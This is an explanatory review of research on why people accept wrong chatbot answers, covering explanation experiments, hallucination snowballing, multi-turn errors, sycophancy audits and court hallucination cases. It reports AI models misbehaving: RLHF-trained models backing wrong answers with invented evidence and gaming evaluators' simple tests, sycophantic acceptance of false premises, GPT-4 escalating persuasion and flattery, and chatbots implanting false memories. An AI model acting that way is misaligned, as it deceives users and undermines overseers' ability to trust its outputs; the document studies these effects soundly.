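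A bigger difficulty is that the content of the explanations changed along with their certainty. When told to sound unsure, the models often gave reasons for doubt. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the right answer was velocity. The unsure explanation gave a reason to doubt this answer, suggesting that the carts might have different velocities before and after the collision, while the sure one supported it by stating that they would end up with the same velocity. If explanations increased belief more when they sounded sure, this difference in content could be the reason.

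A better-controlled experiment would keep the explanation fixed and change only the opening. For example, some people would read "I am sure that you have 60 days" and others would read "I am not sure, but you may have 60 days", both followed by the same sentence about slow post.

GeekWeek's *Miłe chatboty częściej się mylą i sieją dezinformację. Naukowcy ostrzegają*, a Polish news report, describes University of Oxford research in which scientists adjusted several models to respond more warmly. The adjusted models made more errors and were 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Warmth may therefore both produce more errors and make people more likely to accept them.

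Suppose that making a chatbot friendlier raises its errors from 10 to 12 per 100 answers and the share of errors that users accept from 60% to 70%. Accepted errors then rise from 6 to 8.4 per 100 answers. The friendlier wording contributes to both increases, but neither increase has to cause the other.

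## Experiments on explanations shown with wrong answers

The sentence about slow post may make Marta doubt the deadline if it looks weak to her, or lead her to stop looking if it sounds sensible. Several research teams have counted how often people accept right and wrong AI answers shown with different explanations or with none.

### Exam problems with five kinds of explanation

Palod and colleagues, whose participants judged four right and four wrong answers to exam problems that they mostly couldn't solve, randomly assigned 125 people to five groups of 25. All the answers came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and each group saw them in a different form:

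- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace;
- the answer with a summary of the trace, which another model had condensed to under 250 words;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which a third model, DeepSeek V3, argued that it was right;
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which V3 gave reasons why it might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

The prompt for the one-sided explanation told V3 to defend the answer, so it did so for right and wrong answers alike.

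| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination, in points | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones, whereas mere persuasion would have raised both. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was at least 15 points with every kind of explanation, and the full trace did as well as the two-sided explanation. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that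 only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Two other statements in the paper conflict with the table. The first is that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In the table, the answer alone had the highest false trust. A footnote suggests that people with little knowledge of the subject couldn't tell right from wrong when they saw only the answer. That is probably true, but it implies that they learned something from the explanations. The second statement is that only the two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The summary also did both, by smaller amounts.

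The experiment is too small to settle the matter. Each group made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. (The percentages for two groups fit 24 people better than 25.) If every judgement is treated as independent, the trace's advantage in discrimination over the answer alone is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 34. The two-sided explanation's effect on acceptance of wrong answers could have been anything from a 21-point drop to a 7-point rise. The clearest change is that people accepted more right answers when they saw the full trace, but the interval for that increase starts at about 2 points. Reliably detecting the trace's apparent advantage would take roughly 80 people per group. Half of the judgements of wrong answers also concerned the same two problems, so one unusual problem could have shifted the results.

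The data therefore fit the view that these explanations mostly persuade, but they fit the opposite view slightly better.

### Explanations that people found helpful

After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked whether the explanation had helped the participant understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full traces. Yet V3 had written the one-sided explanations from the question and the answer, without seeing R1's reasoning, so they couldn't have described how R1 reached the answer.

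People were much more likely to accept an answer when they felt they had understood, accepting 86.7% of the answers whose trace they called helpful and 35.6% of the others. But that feeling was a weak guide to whether the answer was right. The published figures imply that about 45% of the answers with a "helpful" trace were wrong, compared with about 56% of those with an "unhelpful" one. People's judgments of the answers were correct 66.7% of the time when they found the trace unhelpful and 55.8% of the time when they found it helpful. They rated the trace after judging the answer, so people who had just rejected an answer may have been inclined to say that its trace hadn't helped.

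Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found a similar pattern with 136 people who judged an AI's answers to questions about a text. Some saw a written explanation, others saw the text with the supposedly relevant words highlighted, and control groups saw neither. Participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to perform worse. However, Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that any distrustful person would have done fairly well, because the AI was wrong half of the time. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

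### When the explanation defends a wrong verdict

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool other players. GPT-3.5 received ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, labelled each claim true or false and explained why. Nobody told it which side to take, so its wrong explanations were ordinary mistakes, unlike the wrong explanations V3 was instructed to write. GPT-3.5 labelled 78% of the claims correctly.

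The five groups had 16 people each. The columns below divide the same claims by whether GPT-3.5 judged them correctly, even for the groups that didn't see its verdict.

| What people saw | Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
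| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who saw an explanation accepted 65% of GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts and judged those claims less accurately than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Some said quotations from Wikipedia had convinced them, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

Yet people's overall accuracy was almost the same with the explanation (74%) as with the paragraphs (73%), and they spent one minute per claim with the explanation instead of two and a half. If people behaved the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, they would judge more claims correctly with the explanation when the AI was right more than about 70% of the time, and with the paragraphs when it was right less often. Current models would be right more often than that on many questions, but a user who reads only explanations would still catch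 few of their errors.

People who read an AI's explanation also see its verdict, and they may accept the verdict without being persuaded by the reasons. To separate the two effects, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) compared verdicts with and without reasons in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. In the main analysis, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false". Others saw the label followed by "because" and a reason that GPT-3 had generated.

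Wrong labels raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a misleading explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The label alone accounted for about 70% of the total shift in both cases. The researchers had selected the explanations for relevance and quality, so less polished ones might have added less.

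Danry and colleagues also emphasize that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They didn't preregister this analysis, and the difference may partly reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can raise their rating only a little when the AI agrees, but can lower it a lot when the AI disagrees.

People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection weren't measurably less likely to be misled by the explanations. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, by contrast, people who enjoyed thinking hard were misled less often. Those experiments used puzzles that people can solve by thinking, but people usually can't work out that way whether a headline about an unfamiliar event is true.

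### Arguments for and against

People may judge false explanations more critically when they can compare them with others. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with help from AI assistants. For some suggestions, the researchers had instructed the model to give a false justification. When people rated the suggestions separately, the false justifications did not detectably change how much they trusted the assistant, and average ratings were close to 4 out of 5. When they compared the suggestions side by side, they ranked those with false justifications lower.

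Ranking forces people to choose, so it can turn a faint preference into a clear difference. The headlines also had no right answer, and nobody checked that the supposedly honest justifications were faithful. Sharma and colleagues give some reason to think that comparing explanations helps people spot bad ones, but they don't show that it stops people from accepting wrong answers.

Two-sided explanations give the reader the case for and against an answer in one reply. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, these explanations raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on those it got right. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw both sides accepted 11 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and 6 points fewer of the right ones than people who saw only the case in favour.

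One reason for the loss is that a model can argue well for a false claim. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. GPT-3.5's argument in favour repeated this, while its argument against correctly put him fifth. Both were equally fluent, so a reader who didn't follow baseball had no way to choose between them. However, a weak argument can reveal which side is wrong. About 27% of the reasons people gave for their judgements were that both sides had reached the same conclusion, for instance when the model couldn't argue for its assigned side and agreed with the other.

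Arguments against a correct answer can also be vague. When R1 had solved a calculus problem correctly, V3's argument against the solution was that a symmetry rule might be misapplied and that somebody might get −1 instead of 1. The solution contained neither mistake. Such warnings apply to almost any calculation, so they do little to help people decide which answers to reject.

Two-sided explanations would probably be less useful with a good chatbot than both experiments suggest. With Palod and colleagues' acceptance rates, they lead to more correct judgements than one-sided explanations only if the AI is right less than about 64% of the time. With Si and colleagues' rates, the limit is 60%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, people who saw both sides would reject 11 to 13 extra right answers for every extra wrong one they caught. Two-sided explanations, like forced pauses, would be a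 poor default for everyday questions.

### Links to sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources together. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population. For each question, they saw an answer from an invented AI called Theta, with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable links. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

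| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with the bare answer more often when it was wrong because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a trial run. Comparing the rows is more informative, and shows that the explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5. The one-sided explanation in Palod and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect, raising agreement by 14 and 4 points. The gap between the two increases isn't large enough to rule out chance in either experiment, but both results suggest that an explanation written to defend an answer mostly persuades people and informs them a little.

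Source links alone, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers by about 9 points. Of the four versions, links without an explanation were best for catching errors, though ordinary chatbots seldom answer that way.

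Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link, while 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

These sources were also better than many that users will see. Kim and colleagues found that all of them existed, were relevant and were mostly accurate. An evaluation they cite found that AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made statements that the sources didn't support.

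Si and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding Wikipedia paragraphs to an explanation. On claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, people were 43% accurate with both and 35% accurate with the explanation alone, but with 16 people per group, this difference could be due to chance. The explanation was based on the same paragraphs. When the paragraphs lacked some of the evidence, the explanation was wrong more often, and readers who checked it against them were missing the same facts.

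Explanations may do more harm by discouraging further questions than by changing people's minds. Kim and colleagues let participants write a follow-up question to Theta if they weren't satisfied with its answer. Participants did this 65.3% of the time when Theta gave only a wrong answer, but 27.6% of the time when it added an explanation. Marta might have asked where the 60 days came from if the chatbot hadn't already given a reason.

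Asking follow-up questions isn't a reliable safeguard either. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated itself.

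### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In most of these experiments, a model argued persuasively for a wrong answer because the researchers asked it to. Ordinary chatbots aren't given that instruction, but Palod and colleagues suggest that training on human approval could have a similar effect. They didn't test this, though an earlier experiment did.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a small model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers then trained the model to get high scores from a second model that predicted human approval. Evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, without knowing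 which version of the model they were judging.

Training barely changed how often the model was right. But on questions that both versions got wrong, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the answers before training and 65.1% after. When the predictor had learned from general comparisons of chatbot replies, acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Although Wen and colleagues hadn't asked the model to mislead anyone, after training it supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue.

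In a second task, evaluators could run and test computer programs for ten minutes. The researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a trial had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. After this training, the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The trained model's programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test the evaluator wrote but failed others.

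These results are stronger evidence of cause than most in this field because the questions stayed the same and only the training changed. But they are dated, since both models had about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The evaluators also had limited time. The size of the effect in a current chatbot depends on how its developer trains it. For example, rewarding verified answers would reduce the advantage of an argument that merely sounds right.

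### What gives a wrong answer away

People who reject a wrong AI answer most often say that its explanation contradicted itself. In Si and colleagues' study, this made up 40.7% of the reasons given by participants who saw only GPT-3.5's explanation and rejected its wrong verdict. One claim said that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called this false, but its explanation said that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. Readers could see that these facts supported the claim without knowing anything about Hughes.

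Theta's wrong explanations sometimes contained the same kind of mistake. One said that Brazil had more than two thirds of South America's people, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Dividing these gives roughly half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations didn't. Only three questions had such contradictions, so part of the gap may be due to the questions themselves.

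Contradictions are useful because they tend to accompany errors. Kim and colleagues found them in 3 of 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones. Since nine of the wrong explanations had no contradictions, a consistent explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right. It will be weaker if models learn to avoid contradictions without making fewer mistakes. Danry and colleagues report that people found explanations less credible when the reason didn't logically support the conclusion, but a logical argument can start from a false fact. For example, "The law protects small businesses from slow post, so you have 60 days from arrival" is hard to fault on logic alone.

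Steps that readers can check protect them better. In the calculus problem that R1 solved, the one-sided explanation relied on the fact that 1/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) add up to 1. A participant who couldn't evaluate the integral could still confirm this with school algebra. If an explanation sets out every step towards a wrong answer, at least one step must be false or fail to follow, so a reader who checks them all will find the error. The sentence about slow post names no law or document that a reader could check. Incomplete checks can still miss errors, however. Wen and colleagues' programmers checked the faulty programs only on simple cases, which the programs passed.

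The effect of an explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. Palod and colleagues asked people how well they knew each problem before showing them the AI's answer. Those who said they couldn't solve it judged the answer correctly 46.7% of the time when it came without an explanation, no better than guessing. They reached 58.9% with the full trace and 56.7% with the two-sided explanation. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did best without an explanation, at 80.0%, compared with 63.6% with the full trace and 61.5% with the two-sided explanation. The groups are small, so this reversal may be chance, but a long trace or a list of doubts may also have made some people second-guess what they knew.

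People can also be wrong about what they know. When participants in Si and colleagues' study rejected a correct explanation, the most common reason (46.4%) was their own knowledge or a guess. One participant accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz, the former island prison, because they had taken a tour there and thought they remembered it.

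## How an accepted error carries into later work

Marta now asks the chatbot for a week-by-week plan for her appeal. The conversation already contains "60 days", and she writes her messages as if the figure were right. The error can spread through the chatbot's replies, her own messages, and what she remembers after closing the chat.

### When the model justifies its own mistake

A model builds on its own earlier statements as it writes, so one false statement tends to lead to more text that agrees with it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) uses "snowballing" for errors that a model makes only because it has already made another.

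"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" describes a test of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. GPT-4 got 83% wrong and ChatGPT 60%. In one case, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9,677 is not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677. (The product is 9,685.) When asked separately, it recognized that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. When the researchers showed each model its own false justifications in new conversations, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as false and ChatGPT 67%.

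Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working through the question. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question moved the reasoning ahead of the answer. This eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But an early mistake in the reasoning could still lead to further errors. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it could identify as false when asked about it separately.

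The prime-number questions are the weakest part of this evidence. The right answer was always "yes" at first and "no" in the follow-up, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have produced the same pattern. That tendency can't explain the results on the senator and flight questions, where the models wrongly answered "yes" and then correctly rejected their own justification.

The experiment tested old models and involved no users, but it shows one part of compound failure producing another, because the models gave a wrong answer first and then a false explanation that followed from it. It also suggests that Marta could check by asking in a new chat whether her city extends deadlines for slow post, without mentioning the 60 days.

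Many newer models reason before they answer, which removes the simplest cause of snowballing. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a more general mechanism, in which some words in a conversation make associated words more likely. Mentioning *The Lion King*, for example, makes "Elton John" more likely. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer would make an associated false output more likely in the same way, whether or not the model reasons first.

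### Early guesses in long conversations

People using AI models often leave out details and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The study split up complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

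In one problem, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The last piece of information is that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before receiving this will answer three hours, when the right answer is five. It then has to abandon its first answer.

Scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, than when models received the whole instruction at once. The drop varied by task. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on arithmetic. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but results became much less consistent. For the same instruction, the gap between a model's best and worst conversations averaged about 50 percentage points. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

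Laban and colleagues attribute the drop partly to models answering too early and then relying on their own wrong attempts. Another of their tests supports this. After revealing the details one at a time, the simulated user restated all of them in a final message:

| | All details in one message | One detail per turn | One detail per turn, then all restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 59.1% | 76.6% |
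| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4% | 50.4% | 66.5% |

The last message gave the model the same details as the single message in the first column, and the model had already had chances to get the answer right, yet it scored 14 to 18 points lower. The earlier conversation lowered its score, most plausibly because it contained the model's own wrong answers, though the extra length may also have contributed.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis and blame a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. They report a method that substantially reduces the drop in a range of models. If they are right, developers can fix much of the problem without building more capable models. But the two explanations overlap, because a model that misreads an incomplete request will probably also answer too early.

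The simulated users didn't behave like most people, since they gave out information in small pieces and never went off topic. They also never believed a wrong answer, so these results concern how an error affects the model, not the user. Still, Marta would do better to start a new chat and paste in the whole notice than to keep adding details to the old one. But if she opens the new chat with "My appeal is due on 3 May", the error will carry over.

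### When the user repeats the error

When a user repeats a model's mistake back to it, the model may treat the mistake as information from the user. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit that tested for this with 1,000 films, 1,000 novels and more than 40,000 questions. The researchers had five leading models generate true and false statements about a film or book, then asked each model in a separate conversation to verify them. Finally, they put the model's own false statements into casual remarks, such as "For me, I really love the scene where...".

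A researcher on the project explains in The Laconia Daily Sun that models sometimes accepted a statement they had already identified as false. In one conversation about a film, ChatGPT accepted a made-up reference to Hitler and elaborated on it. No model was fully consistent. Stuff (2026) reports that Claude resisted false statements best, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind.

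The recent audit is close to Marta's situation, in which a user repeats a model's falsehood back to it. However, the models had produced these falsehoods on request, and a remark about a favourite scene invites a friendly reply more than a correction. A model that accepts a false claim about a film might be more likely to correct one about a tax deadline.

The subject seems to matter. Kelley's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes a 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*, for which University of Arizona researchers repeated false statements to seven models over long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics, so they may also do worse on questions about one city's tax rules. The newest model tested was DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, so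 the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

Errors in medical questions can spread in the same way. Medical Economics (2025) reports a test in which physicians wrote 300 case descriptions, each with one false detail, such as an invented disease. Without safeguards, the six models tested repeated or elaborated on the false detail in up to 83% of cases, often confidently explaining a condition that doesn't exist.

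Models trained to sound warmer agree more readily with users' false beliefs, but those beliefs aren't the main reason for their extra errors. In the Oxford paper *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the warmer models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when users stated a wrong belief and 6.8 points higher on plain questions, so the belief added only about 4 points.

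Starting a new chat may not remove the error if the chatbot keeps notes about the user. Penn State reports research in which models became most agreeable when they stored a short user profile in memory. The study was about agreement in general and didn't track particular errors. But if a profile includes a wrong deadline, such as "appeal due 3 May", it would carry that date into every later conversation.

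### When the user objects

Suppose that Marta has doubts and asks the chatbot to justify the 60 days. The answer may come back stronger. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study of 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies. (An abstract of Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants. The 72 may be only those who tried to validate the model's output.)

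When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and other supporting material. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and assured them it was making an effort, but kept its conclusion. After further challenges, it combined appeals to its credibility, logic and its rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that much of the data was unrequested, and that its volume could lead consultants to override their own expert judgement.

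The apologies are perhaps the most misleading part. A reply that begins "You are correct in your assessment" sounds like a correction, so a hurried reader may not notice that the recommendation hasn't changed.

Downes, who writes about learning technology, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, the model wasn't necessarily defending an error when it defended a recommendation. The researchers also observed conversations without assigning some consultants to object and others not to, so they can't show that objections caused the escalation. A tally of the model's tactics doesn't show how often consultants gave in, either. The study is good evidence of how GPT-4 replied to professionals, but much weaker evidence that its replies made them accept errors.

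By contrast, four of the seven models in the Arizona study corrected their errors every time they were given a second chance, according to Kelley. But some models also switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, and a model that gives way to any objection will abandon right answers too. Marta therefore learns little about which deadline is right from whether the chatbot stands by its 60-day answer or retracts it. The consultancy study's researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat instead.

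### What stays in the user's mind

A correction doesn't always undo the effect of a false belief. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a standard experiment, people read that a warehouse fire broke out near a cupboard containing paint and gas cylinders, and later that the cupboard was empty. Many remember the correction but still mention the paint or gas when asked what made the fire so fierce. The false detail explained the fire's intensity, and the correction offers no other explanation.

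Marta could keep believing the explanation after she learns that the answer was wrong. Her accountant tells her in April that the deadline was 31 March, and she believes him. But nobody mentions slow post, so next year she may still assume that small businesses get extra time if their letters arrive late.

Repetition can also make an error more believable. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) describes a well-established tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. The effect appears in people aged 5 to 80 and does not seem to depend on the statement's source. Experiments typically use statements that participants are unlikely to know to be true or false, and Marta is in a similar position. She has now seen the 60-day figure in the first answer, the plan and her own calendar, although all three come from one source.

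Few researchers have tested how AI-generated misinformation affects people's thinking, according to *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025). The most direct evidence on correction is encouraging and comes from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, arguments for the theory raised belief in it by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale.

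The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted each false claim in a second conversation. Belief fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief first rose by 11.9 points, then fell by 14.6 after the correction.

So beliefs that come from a chatbot aren't especially hard to correct, at least when the correction is quick and thorough. Few users will get a correction like that. The city's rejection letter would reach Marta weeks later and state the right deadline without addressing the story about slow post. Costello and colleagues also measured belief right after the correction, when participants knew that the researchers had deceived them and could guess what answer was expected. The result doesn't show what participants believed a month later.

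Before the correction, the misleading conversations also raised belief in other conspiracy theories that the AI hadn't discussed. They raised trust in generative AI by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, while conversations that argued against the theory raised it by 0.37. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may therefore be a little readier to accept the next one, though the experiments didn't test that directly.

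A chatbot can alter memories as well as beliefs. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues studied chatbots that slipped subtle falsehoods into conversations. According to PsyPost, people who talked to a misleading chatbot formed the most false memories and also became less confident in their accurate ones. That could make errors harder to catch, because people who doubt their memories are less likely to trust them over the chatbot's version. The experiment tested only immediate recall.

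The closest evidence on longer periods is about skill. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (June 2026) describes a study in which 67 people judged pairs of headlines and images over four weeks. With a chatbot's help, they were 21% more accurate at spotting fake news. By week four, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of the participants felt they were improving even as their performance declined. Chatbots that asked guiding questions were associated with better unaided performance later than chatbots that gave direct answers.

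The study suggests that people who rely on AI may become worse at catching its later mistakes, but it didn't follow any particular error, so it can't show how long one lasts. MIT News mentions no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. If there was none, boredom or harder items in later weeks could explain some of the decline. The sample is also small for a study that compared several styles of conversation.

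### How errors accumulate

The evidence on snowballing, early guesses and the acceptance of repeated falsehoods comes from tests of models in which researchers or software played the user. Experiments with people show that misleading chatbots can create false beliefs and memories, and that correcting the beliefs quickly can reverse them. The consultancy study observed real users but had no controlled comparison. None of these studies tracked one accepted error through a person's later decisions, so any estimate of the total effect depends on assumptions.

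The simplest calculation treats a piece of work as *n* steps, each with the same chance *e* of introducing an error:

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1 - e)^n$$

If each step has a 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 20 steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If the user catches half of the errors at once, uncaught errors occur at a rate of 1% per step, and the chance of at least one in 20 steps is 18%. Catching half may be optimistic, since people who consulted the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment followed about 80% of its wrong answers. If the user caught only a fifth of the errors, the chance would be 28%.

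The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step matters and that nothing later reveals a mistake. None of these assumptions is realistic, and changing them one at a time gives quite different results:

| Assumption about the 20 steps | Chance of at least one error | Average number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% per step, independent | 33% | 0.40 |
| Half of the errors caught at once | 18% | 0.20 |
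| 11% per step in a tenth of projects, 1% in the rest | 25% | 0.40 |
| 2% per step until the first error, 20% afterwards | 33% | 1.0 |
| Only 8 of the steps affect the result | 15% | 0.16 |
| Each later step has a 10% chance of exposing an error | 16% at the end | 0.18 at the end |

In the third row, errors cluster in subjects that the model knows poorly. The average error rate is still 2%, but fewer projects are affected, and those projects have more errors on average. The fourth row represents snowballing, which doesn't change the chance of a first error, so the 33% still holds. But an affected project now has about three errors on average instead of 1.2. The 20% is invented, since none of the studies above measured it in ordinary use.

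Laban and colleagues' results don't fit the formula well either. The formula predicts that risk grows with every turn, but when they split the same instructions into two to eight pieces, performance dropped at two and changed little after that. For that kind of task, most of the harm seems to come from answering before all the information is available, and the length of the conversation matters less. However, their pieces were parts of one problem, and the risk in a long project made up of separate questions could follow the formula more closely.

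The fifth row applies when some steps don't use the earlier answers. A wrong deadline puts the wrong date in Marta's calendar but doesn't affect her argument that the city overvalued her bakery. Errors in such a project add up but don't make one another worse.

Whether later steps are likely to expose a mistake depends on the work. A program with a false assumption may crash the first time someone runs it. A made-up quotation causes no such failure, and Axios reports that *The New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in a published book about AI and truth. The mistake in Marta's plan is also hard to notice, because the dates are consistent with each other and nothing in the bakery will show that they are wrong. It will most likely be discovered at the accountant's appointment in mid-April, two weeks after the real deadline and after the oven deposit has been paid.

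## Cases and audits from real use

Courts have documented hundreds of people who accepted a chatbot's wrong answers and filed them with a judge. The other side looks up the citations, the judge asks where they came from, and the filer's explanation becomes public. Few other fields have such detailed records of an error, from the chatbot's answer to its consequences.

### Counting the court cases

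Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, runs a public database of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds cases through tips, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags court decisions.

Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually invented citations. He makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and calls this a judgement call.

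The entries seem fairly reliable. In 2025, a researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society selected the US cases involving lawyers and read the court orders. The researcher removed only three of the 117 cases, one because it was a duplicate and two because people without lawyers had written the filings.

People without lawyers account for about 60% of the cases and lawyers for 40%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). So most of these people were in a position more like Marta's than like that of a professional who should have known better.

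The database is less useful for comparing countries. When it held 1,600 cases, 1,116 came from the United States and 59 from Britain, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is strong because court information is more accessible there. Lee (2026), a British barrister, keeps his own list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which had reached 100 UK cases by October, including suspected ones.

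The number of new cases appears to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven and a half weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

Some of the decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. Earlier in the year, he described a plateau of 350 to 400 decisions a quarter in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. The totals for the first two quarters are now higher than that, which suggests he added cases later. The third-quarter total would have to grow by 16% to match the second. The fourth quarter is on course for about 200 decisions, so it would need a much larger increase to erase the drop.

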